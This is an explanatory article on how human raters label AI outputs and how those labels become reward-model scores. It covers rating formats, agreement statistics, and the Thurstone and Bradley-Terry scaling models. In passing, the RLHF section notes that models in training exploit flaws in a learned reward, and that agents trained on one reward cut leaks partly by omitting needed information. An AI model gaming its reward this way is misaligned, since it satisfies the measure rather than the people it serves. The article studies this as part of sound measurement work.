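# Reference exemplars and comparative judgment for collecting human feedback on AI outputs

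## What are raters asked to do, and what makes a label reliable?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of a system's outputs. There is no automatic test of quality for much of what a language model writes, such as advice, summaries, or letters of complaint, so developers pay people to read it and judge how good it is. The literature has many names for these people, including "rater." A rater's judgment is called a label, and it can be a score, a choice between outputs, or a few sentences of explanation.

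Developers can ask for that verdict in several ways. A rater can score each output on its own or choose the better of two. Fitting a scale of quality to many such choices is known as comparative judgment. Developers can also give all raters the same standard to judge against, either a reference response (one fixed answer to the same prompt) or a set of exemplars (samples of work whose quality someone has already settled). Education researchers were comparing these options on school essays long before developers needed to grade chatbots.

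A rating format can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another. For example, raters may agree and still be wrong, or they may agree on which answer is better but use the scale differently, so that one gives a 4 where another gives a 3.

### How a label reaches a model

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which developers first train a model on good example answers. The model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and most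 developers fit these scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

Preference labels are expensive. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. It also says that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels they use. Many teams buy no labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, relied entirely on scores from a reward model published by others for its RLHF stage. It put that stage last because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in a learned reward. Any noise in the original labels affects every team that reuses the reward model.

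*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is an example of current practice. It presents a dataset for studying AI agents that disclose too much when they write messages on a user's behalf. Its 599 raters came from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each rater read a scenario, the user's instruction and two candidate messages, then marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. The rater then chose the better message overall and wrote down why. The interface showed an AI-written list of what each message contained only after these steps, and the rater could then revise their answers. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 sets of labels, with at least two sets per pair.

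Tamber and colleagues turned these labels into a reward in two ways. In the first, they trained a reward model on the preferences and the leak labels, dropping the omission labels because raters had marked too few omissions to learn from. In the second, they instead gave an ordinary language model the raters' labels and reasons for the two original messages, and had it use them to compare new messages for the same scenario. Three small models trained on the first reward leaked less, but partly by withholding more information. Their omission rates rose from 41–53% to 59–62%, because the reward model had no omission labels to learn from and could not penalise omissions. The second reward gave the highest share of messages with neither fault for all three models.

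Labels can also be used to evaluate a model without training it. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons scored 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery, using four-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

### One prompt through four formats

Suppose the prompt is "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" Answer A is "up to a week, if you refrigerate them within two hours of cooking". Answer B is "about a week". Answer C is "three to five weeks", which is true of raw eggs but not boiled ones.

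With **absolute rating**, the rater sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. One rater might give A, B and C the scores 5, 4 and 2, while a stricter rater who ranks them the same way gives 4, 3 and 1. The scores record how good the rater thinks each answer is and how far apart the answers are, but they also depend on the rater's own idea of what a 4 means. Raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which had experts judge aesthetic quality, the raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

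A **pairwise preference** removes that problem because a rater's strictness applies to both answers at once. Both raters choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. But these choices don't show how good each answer is. If the only alternative to C had been an answer of "three months", C would have won and received the same label as A. Lambert's textbook notes that in real data, too, the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered. Some interfaces capture roughly how far apart the answers are by letting raters mark one as "slightly" or "much" better, though the textbook describes early work that collected eight such grades and then reduced them to a win or loss for training.

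Reward model scores also lack an absolute level. *Rufus-Air* scored three public datasets with one reward model, and the preferred answers in one dataset averaged −4.23 while the rejected answers in another averaged 12.08. The paper warns against ranking the datasets by these averages, because such scores have no shared zero.

Asking raters to pick one favourite from a larger set records even less information. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, people scored every answer from 1 to 100, so any two answers to a prompt can be ordered and the gap between them estimated. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four answers and left the other three unranked.

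In a **comparison with a reference response**, the developer chooses one answer beforehand, such as "up to one week in the fridge, peeled or in the shell", and the rater compares each candidate with it. The rater might mark A as slightly better, B as slightly worse and C as much worse. Ten candidates need only ten comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 45. But the method doesn't rank two answers that are both marked "slightly better", and a verdict of "much worse" depends on how good the reference was. The reference changes with each prompt, and its quality may change too.

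**Placement on a benchmark scale** uses a graded series of exemplars. The rater might see five answers to household questions, which a panel has already scored from 1 to 5, and pick the one closest in quality to the new answer. If the exemplar scored 2 is a clear, confident answer with a serious factual error, C belongs next to it, and the strict rater has less room to give C a 1. In principle, a score can mean the same level of quality across raters and prompts. But it doesn't record differences smaller than one step on the scale, and somebody has to choose and score the exemplars first.

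### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the degree to which labels would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. Validity is the degree to which they measure the intended quality. Labels can be reliable without being valid. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them.

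The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that people agree by luck, and they do so more often when one label is much commoner than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than luck. The three questions that Tamber and colleagues put to their raters show how much it matters (the chance column follows from the other two):

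| Question | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which message is better? | 78.1% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Does it leak? | 78.4% | 51% | 0.56 |
| Does it omit something needed? | 75.8% | 72% | 0.12 |

Raters marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything. Two people marking omissions at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time ($0.165^2 + 0.835^2$), so the real raters' agreement was about 3 points above chance, out of a possible 28.

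Kappa is uninformative when raters give nearly every item the same label. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which is 99.5% agreement but a kappa of exactly zero. The raters may have been excellent, but with only one rejection between them, kappa can't show whether they were. Labels with a low kappa can also still be useful once several raters' verdicts are pooled. On 30 pairs that Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled themselves, the raters' majority verdict on omissions matched theirs with a kappa of 0.39.

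Kappa in its basic form treats a 5 against a 4 as just as bad as a 5 against a 1. Weighted versions penalise the bigger gap more, and so can Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In Krippendorff's alpha, $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing data. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio thought weighted coefficients were better for many labelling tasks, but conceded that their values are harder to interpret. Agreement scores also depend on what the analyst removed beforehand. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after discarding outlying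 labels and the most disputed items.

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the outputs. It has several forms, some of which count a rater's strictness as error and others of which ignore it. The two egg raters, who gave scores of 5, 4, 2 and 4, 3, 1, have an exact agreement of 0% and a slightly negative kappa. Their ICC is 0.82 if strictness counts as error and 1.00 if it is ignored. Had they given pairwise preferences, they would have agreed every time. Three answers are far too few for a real study, but studies do report each of these measures as reliability.

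Unlike the measures so far, which compare different people, test-retest reliability compares a person's labels with their own earlier ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged a total of 75 of their own pairwise comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The second figure comes from only 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance, but 68% is low for people choosing between two answers to their own questions. The researchers fitted and tested their model on the clear preferences only.

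To calculate split-half reliability, researchers randomly divide the raters into two groups, use each group's judgments to score every output, and correlate the two sets of scores. Comparative judgment researchers more often report scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the variance in the fitted scores is not measurement error.

Comparing raters requires outputs that more than one person has judged, and many datasets have none. Jha could not include PRISM because only one participant rated each conversation, and urges developers to keep every rater's individual labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports that it has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. PRISM can still be used to check each rater's scores against their other scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared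 pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and found that the typical PRISM rater's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of the pairs. Some of those differences may be justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

### Why 75% agreement is not a correlation of 0.75

Studies of pairwise preferences tend to report percentage agreement, while studies of ratings tend to report correlations, so their reliability figures aren't directly comparable.

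Percent agreement and correlation have different chance levels. Two raters who choose at random agree on half of all two-way choices, while two raters who score at random have a correlation of zero. If each option wins about half the time, 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa and the correlation between the two raters' choices are both 0.50.

A second calculation makes the trap clearer. Take two raters whose scores for single answers correlate at 0.75. Now let the same two people, with the same impressions in their heads, choose the better of two answers picked at random. If their impressions follow a normal distribution, they will make the same choice in

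$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.75)}{\pi} \approx 77\%$$

of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.54. So 0.75, 77% and 0.54 can all describe the same two people with the same opinions. Anyone who puts the preference kappa of 0.54 beside the rating correlation of 0.75 will decide that ratings are more reliable. Put the 77% beside the share of exact matches on a five-point scale, which will be well below that if the scores are spread out, and preferences seem to win. A fair comparison needs the same measure for both formats, on the same outputs, with the same number of judgments behind each label.

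### What extra raters buy

The number of judgments matters because averaging cancels errors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability $\rho_n$ of the average of $n$ raters when a single rater has reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, using two raters raises it to 0.67 and using three raises it to 0.75. Each additional rater helps less, so reaching 0.80 takes four raters and reaching 0.90 takes nine. The same formula adjusts a split-half correlation, because each half contains only half of the raters. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the estimated reliability of the full panel is 0.75.

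In Kara and Işık's study, the ICC for overall quality was 0.524 for one surgeon and 0.768 for the average of three. For accuracy, it was 0.25 and 0.50. Both pairs fit the formula because this form of the ICC builds it in. Raising the ICC for accuracy to 0.80 would take twelve surgeons. Accuracy had a low ICC even though the three surgeons gave the top mark in 207 of 270 scores and no answer averaged below 3 out of 4. When nearly every output is good, the outputs differ too little for the ICC to be high, so the same raters, taking the same care, would look more reliable on a worse chatbot.

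The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make mistakes independently. Errors they share do not cancel out. If most of a panel wrongly believes that boiled eggs keep as long as raw ones, adding more people like them will make answer C's high score more repeatable but no more accurate.

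## How do comparisons become a scale?

A single pairwise preference shows which of two answers a rater thinks is better, but not by how much. Many raters' preferences on the same pair also show the size of the gap, because raters disagree more often when the answers are close in quality. If 95 out of 100 people choose A over B, the gap is probably wide, and if 52 do, it is narrow. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone in 1927, gives an equation that turns such proportions into distances.

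### Thurstone's law

Thurstone wanted to measure things for which no physical instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples several times won't always pick the same one. The impression a sample makes must therefore vary from one occasion to the next.

Suppose that the impressions made by sample 1 follow a normal distribution with mean $S_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that those made by sample 2 have mean $S_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. On each occasion the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so sample 1 wins whenever the first impression minus the second is above zero. This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is $S_1 - S_2$ and its variance is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the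 two impressions. The share of wins therefore depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean difference from zero. Thurstone worked backwards from the share of wins to the distance:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of their impressions, which are larger for ambiguous samples. The term $x_{12}$ is the observed share of wins for sample 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 1.28 for 90%, and it is negative when sample 1 loses more often than it wins.

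The correlation $r$ reflects anything that affects both impressions at once. A rater in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes $r$ positive. Differences in severity between raters also make it positive. Contrast makes it negative, since a very good sample can make the one beside it look worse.

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every new pair brings one new proportion and also one new correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In Case I, one person judges every pair many times and $r$ is the same for all pairs. Five samples then give ten equations for nine unknowns. In Case II, a group of people judges each pair once, so the spread now includes differences between people. Case III sets $r$ to zero, Case IV adds that the spreads are similar, and Case V makes them equal. If $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ is the unit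 of measurement, Case V reduces to

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}$$

Tsukida and Gupta (2011) write in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that Case V is the most popular version of Thurstone's model, and that the correlations need only be equal, not zero. Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without a test.

He tested the assumption of zero correlation in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, using rankings of 20 handwriting samples by 370 people. From how often each sample took each rank, he calculated what share of people should prefer one sample to another if the impressions were independent. These shares differed from the actual shares by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That is good evidence against strong contrast effects, but the test could not have detected differences in people's mood or severity, because a person who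 thinks better of all 20 samples still puts them in the same order. For the same reason, those differences don't distort the scale.

### A prediction that can fail

Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* uses the seriousness of crimes as an example. Suppose that 90% of judges think crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% think B is worse than C. The distance from A to B must then be much greater than from B to C. In Case V, the distances are 1.28 and 0.13.

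Distances along a line add up, so A and C must be 1.41 apart. At that distance, 92% of judges should think A worse than C. This prediction doesn't use any direct comparisons of A with C, so asking judges to compare them tests Case V. With about 270 judges, sampling error could put the observed share between roughly 87% and 97%, but a share of 80% would mean Case V had failed.

Thurstone then gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. He calculated a position and a spread for each offence and used them to predict what proportion of students would call one offence in each pair more serious than the other. He predicted that 83% would call seduction more serious than forgery, and 82% did. Other predictions were off by 6 or 7 points and occasionally by 8 or 9, which he thought was as close as 266 people could get. That is slightly generous, because the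 standard error of a proportion from 266 people is at most 3 points, so chance should produce only one or two gaps of 8 or 9 points among 171 pairs.

Thurstone had also fitted the scale to the same proportions he then used it to predict. Looking back on this work in *The Measurement of Value*, he described a stricter standard, which was to erase some of the proportions from the table and reconstruct them from the equation.

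Fitting all the offences to one scale can also reverse the result of a direct comparison. When the students compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide more serious, but rape ranked higher on the scale because of the judgments of each against the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to chance. Whatever the cause, the order of two items on a fitted scale can depend on the other items in the set.

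### The Bradley-Terry model

Most work on AI outputs uses a close relative of Case V. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). If A and B have the values $u_A$ and $u_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

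Solving for the distance gives $u_A - u_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds that A wins, in units called logits. Adding distances therefore means multiplying odds. In the crime example, the odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 55 to 45 for B over C, so their product gives odds of 11 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 11/12.

| | A to B (90%) | B to C (55%) | A to C (sum) | Predicted share for A over C |
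|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, Case V | 1.28 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 92.0% |
| Bradley-Terry (logits) | 2.20 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 91.7% |

Telling these two predictions apart would take more than 20,000 judges, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results on real data. The models differ more when items are far apart on the scale. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A in 0.5% of comparisons under Case V and in 1.2% under Bradley-Terry.

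*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that, when people label AI outputs, Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry both assume that each answer has one true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to each value, and that the rater chooses the answer with the higher total. The models differ in whether the difference between a rater's two biases follows a normal distribution (Thurstone) or a logistic one (Bradley-Terry).

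### The reward-model loss

Let $r(x, y)$ be a reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Take a label where the rater chose $y^+$ over $y^-$. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of that choice is $\operatorname{logistic}(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\operatorname{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for the most likely scores into a search for the lowest loss:

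$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \log \operatorname{logistic}\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

This is the usual training loss for a reward model, so training one means fitting Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood, with a neural network computing the scores instead of a list storing them. The loss for one label is 0.11 if the chosen answer scores 2.20 higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.30 if it scores 2.20 lower. When 90% of raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A scores 2.20 higher than B, the same distance as in the crime example.

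Preference datasets rarely contain a percentage like that for any one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public ranking of chatbots in which people had compared 130 models 1.7 million times, so each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons. An answer in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many labels as answers, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. A reward model solves this problem by scoring answers from features they share, so a label on one answer also affects the scores of similar answers.

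### When the model does not fit

Both models place every answer on a single line. Thurstone held in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that all measurement does this, even for the artistic merit of landscapes and "no matter how much the judges might object". Quality can still depend on several things, as long as raters weigh them the same way in every comparison. If they don't, their preferences can be circular. With the three answers about boiled eggs from the previous section, a rater might prefer A to B because A is more complete, B to C because B is accurate, and C to A because C is shorter. No set of scores can match all three preferences.

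*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds such cycles from answers that already had separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In one version, a fourth answer beats the other three on every quality used. Giving each answer a single score can match at most five of the six comparisons, because the scores must contradict at least one comparison in the cycle.

A group can produce a cycle even if each of its members is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example from voting theory. One third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry gives all three answers the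 same score, so it predicts that 50% of raters will prefer A to B, when the real figure is 67%. Thurstone considered it safe to treat a group as one judge only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can order answers as the majority does only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that, if at least three raters rank the answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The same holds if some answers are more likely to rank high, as long as their advantage stays within fixed limits.

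This objection to reward models is weaker than it sounds, because many cycles involve only narrow majorities. In another of their examples, three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and a fourth answer narrowly beats them all. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these figures rank the fourth answer first, reproduce its three results almost exactly and miss the other three by about 2 percentage points each.

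Cycles occur in real data, as Liu and colleagues point out, but not in every dataset. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) reports none in the majority preferences from people's rankings of sushi.

But the two models imply a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Only 69% of the sushi triples met a version of this condition. Some of the others may have failed it by chance, since small errors can reverse the order of similar proportions.

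A dataset can also pass a test for cycles merely because it is small, since most such tests assume there are no cycles unless the data provide enough evidence against this. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a test meant to confirm that there are no cycles.

Some developers use the Bradley-Terry model even though human preferences don't fully fit it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and treats Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation. Its developers correct or give less weight to labels in cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. This may well remove mistakes, but it also removes evidence that raters used more than one standard, so a good fit afterwards is weak evidence for a single scale.

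When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the scores depend on which pairs raters saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the cycle where every majority is two thirds, A comes first if most of the data compares A with B, and C comes first if most of it compares C with A, even though the same raters hold the same opinions in both cases.

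Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. An answer's score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to produce it than the weak model is, whether or not a reader would think the answer better.

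Unequal spreads distort distances without causing a cycle. If two answers are one unit apart and both have a spread of 0.5, the better one wins 92% of the time. If raters disagree widely about one of them, raising its spread to 1.5, the better one wins only 74% of the time, and Case V places the two much closer together. Thurstone later used food as an example. He doubted that people's liking for oysters follows a normal distribution, since it depends so much on whom you ask.

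Spread matters even more when raters choose a favourite from a larger set. In a 1952 lecture, also called *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone imagined two election candidates with the same average popularity. People either loved or hated the first, while the second was uncontroversial. The two would split the vote evenly. If a third candidate like the second joined, the divisive one would keep about half the votes and the other two would get a quarter each. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets would give three equally strong candidates a third each.

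If everyone chooses A over B, both formulas make the distance between them infinite. Other comparisons can keep the estimate finite, but only if, however you divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten something in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to a 1957 result by Ford. An answer that wins every comparison violates the condition, so its estimated score rises without limit.

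A common fix for a unanimous pair is to move half a vote from the winner to the loser. With 10 raters, the odds are then 9.5 to 0.5 and the distance is 2.94 logits. With 100 raters, the distance is 5.29 logits, so its size depends mostly on how many people answered. Another fix is to penalise extreme scores, which keeps them finite but makes the largest distances depend on the strength of the penalty.

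### The missing zero

Suppose you add the same constant $c$ to every value on the scale. For any two items,

$$(u_A + c) - (u_B + c) = u_A - u_B$$

Both models predict choices from this difference alone, so every prediction stays the same. No number of comparisons between single items can reveal $c$.

The zero point is therefore a convention. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, which his students judged the least serious of the 19 offences, but this didn't mean they thought vagrancy harmless. Tsukida and Gupta compare such scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit, where differences in temperature are meaningful but zero is a matter of choice. Another common convention makes the values average zero. The same answer then scores lower if someone adds better answers to the set.

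Comparisons leave more of the scale undetermined for reward models, because raters nearly always compare answers to the same prompt. A developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the probability of any label. Fang and colleagues state that a single convention for setting the zero point is enough only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Same-prompt comparisons don't connect the answers to one prompt with the answers to another. A reward model still gives all of them scores on what looks like one scale, but the labels don't determine whether a 3 on a medical question means the same as a 3 on a poem.

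The unit also depends on the raters, because distances are measured in units of their inconsistency. If a second group of judges were twice as inconsistent about crimes A and B, the 90% would fall to about 74% and the distance in Case V would halve. So two groups can agree completely about the crimes and still produce scales of different lengths.

Thurstone looked for a way to find a true zero. His 1952 lecture describes an experiment in which several hundred people chose between birthday presents, including choices between two presents together and a third alone. With values added up, the constant no longer cancels:

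$$(u_A + c) + (u_B + c) - (u_C + c) = u_A + u_B - u_C + c$$

Such choices can therefore be used to locate zero, and Thurstone later reported that his laboratory had done so. The method works only if two presents together are worth the sum of their separate values. That is plausible for a book and a scarf, but two answers to the same question are not worth twice as much as one.

The alternative is to fix a point on the scale from outside. If raters compare new answers with an exemplar, the exemplar's position can serve as the zero. Two exemplars with different settled scores also fix the unit. For example, if exemplars scored 2 and 4 are placed at 0.5 and 2.5 logits, a new answer at 1.5 logits gets a 3, provided that equal steps in the settled scores correspond to equal distances on the fitted scale. A reference response can serve as the zero only for answers to the same prompt.

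## Why do raters given the same output assign different scores?

In practice, each rater has their own zero point, and it can move while they work. Scores therefore lack a fixed zero point, as comparisons do, even though they appear to have one. A 3 from one rater on Monday may not mean the same as a 3 from another rater, or from the same rater on Friday.

### Differences between raters

The simplest difference is severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who score papers from 0 to 1. One never scores below 0.6 and the other never scores above 0.4, so the worst paper in the first reviewer's pile outscores the best in the second's.

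Reviewers can also space their scores differently. One might give two papers 0.2 and 0.3, while another gives the same papers 0.1 and 0.9. Adding a constant to one reviewer's scores corrects for severity but not for this difference in spacing.

Many people also avoid the ends of a scale. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005), people asked to number tones by pitch were reluctant to use the lowest and highest numbers. The scores of raters who do this bunch in the middle, which makes an excellent output look closer to an ordinary one. But one of the aesthetic experts mentioned earlier mostly used the two ends.

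### Differences within one rater

A rater's standard also depends on what else they have seen. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, explains this with range-frequency theory. People judge an item partly by where it falls between the worst and best items in the set, and partly by how many of the others it beats:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

Here $R$ is the proportion of the range that lies below the item, $F$ is the proportion of items below it, and $w$ is the weight on the range. The judgment $J$ runs from 0 to 1, and the person then converts it to the scale they are given.

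Suppose a batch of answers ranges in quality from 0 to 10, $w$ is 0.5, and one answer has a quality of 6. If 80% of the batch is worse than that answer, $J$ is 0.70, which is 3.8 on a five-point scale. If only 20% is worse, $J$ is 0.40 and the same answer gets 2.6.

Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards to win money and rate their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won 1 to 21 cents a card, usually near the top of that range, and the other won 7 to 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With $w$ at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. In another experiment, people rated a middle-sized square about a quarter of the scale lower when most of the other squares were large.

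The theory may explain drift, a gradual change in a rater's standard. If a model improves between two rounds of labelling and raters start judging its new answers mainly against each other, the average score may not rise. Drift doesn't prove Parducci's theory, though. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that showing people more or fewer blue items changes which colours they call blue, and that both range-frequency theory and a rival theory can predict this change.

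A rater's score can also depend on the item they judged just before. When people number tones by loudness and are told the right number after each one, their next answer leans towards the previous tone and, more weakly, away from the ones before that. But Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, found that people's judgments leaned away from the previous item when they put a borderline item into one of two categories. So a developer can't assume that a poor answer will make the next one look better. Showing each rater the outputs in a different random order stops these effects from favouring any one output, but they still add noise to the scores.

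### How many levels can people recognise?

All this matters more because people don't seem to remember each level of a scale accurately. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected experiments that suggest this. In one, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. They never made mistakes with two or three different tones, rarely with four, and often with five or more. However many tones there were, the answers carried no more information than sorting the tones into about six classes without error. The equivalent figure was five for loudness and four for saltiness, and the average across all the attributes Miller reviewed was 6.5.

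*Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) estimates that listeners can tell apart about 2,000 steps of pitch over the same range when they hear two tones close together, so the limit isn't in their hearing.

Miller thought these results gave some support to the seven-point scales that psychologists already used. Adding more points may not help. In another experiment he describes, people who could report a pointer's position as any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information than people limited to the positions that occurred. However, these experiments varied one attribute at a time. Listeners conveyed more when tones varied in both pitch and loudness, though less than the sum of what they conveyed when each varied alone. Written answers vary in many more ways, so the limit of about six levels may not apply to them.

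### Is every judgment a comparison?

Laming concludes that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, a listener judges a tone's loudness against the tone before it. An examiner may likewise judge an exam script against the previous one, though Laming grants that results for tones don't necessarily apply to scripts.

In one experiment he describes, listeners identified tones better when they first heard a reference tone and were told its number. If the next tone was the same as the reference, they did as well as if they could tell 10.6 tones apart, but the gain did not extend to neighbouring tones. If exemplars work this way, they will help most with outputs that closely match one of them.

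Stewart and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model in which a person estimates how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that distance to the last correct answer. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds three steps higher, the person answers 7. In support, Stewart and colleagues report that only 1.2% of answers in their own experiment placed the new tone on the wrong side of the previous one.

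Another experiment mixed pure tones with hisses. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on people's answers, but the answers also became less accurate. If the previous sound merely biased an absolute judgment, weakening its influence should have made the answers more accurate.

Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, object that people are bad at the comparison this model requires. They showed 16 students lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and asked how many sizes each line was from the one before. When the same line appeared twice in a row, the students noticed only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For the largest differences, they did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues think people more likely compare each line with memories of the whole set, though they concede that people might unconsciously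 make comparisons they can't make when asked.

Stewart and colleagues themselves cite other evidence for lasting memories, from experiments in which people's answers leaned towards the numbering they had used the day before. In *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, Stewart and Matthews (2009) later accepted that people need long-term knowledge of the categories when items are unevenly spaced, but argued that this knowledge could still be relative.

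The objection counts against the claim that people rely only on the last item, but comparing a line with a remembered line is still a comparison. If comparisons with memories count, Laming's thesis is hard to refute and gives no reason to prefer one rating format over another. The important question for raters is whether a visible comparator works better than a remembered one.

Laming's thesis also supports comparative judgment less than its advocates suggest. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) notes that advocates rarely quote his next point, that such judgments are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at judging absolutely, but he didn't think they did either well.

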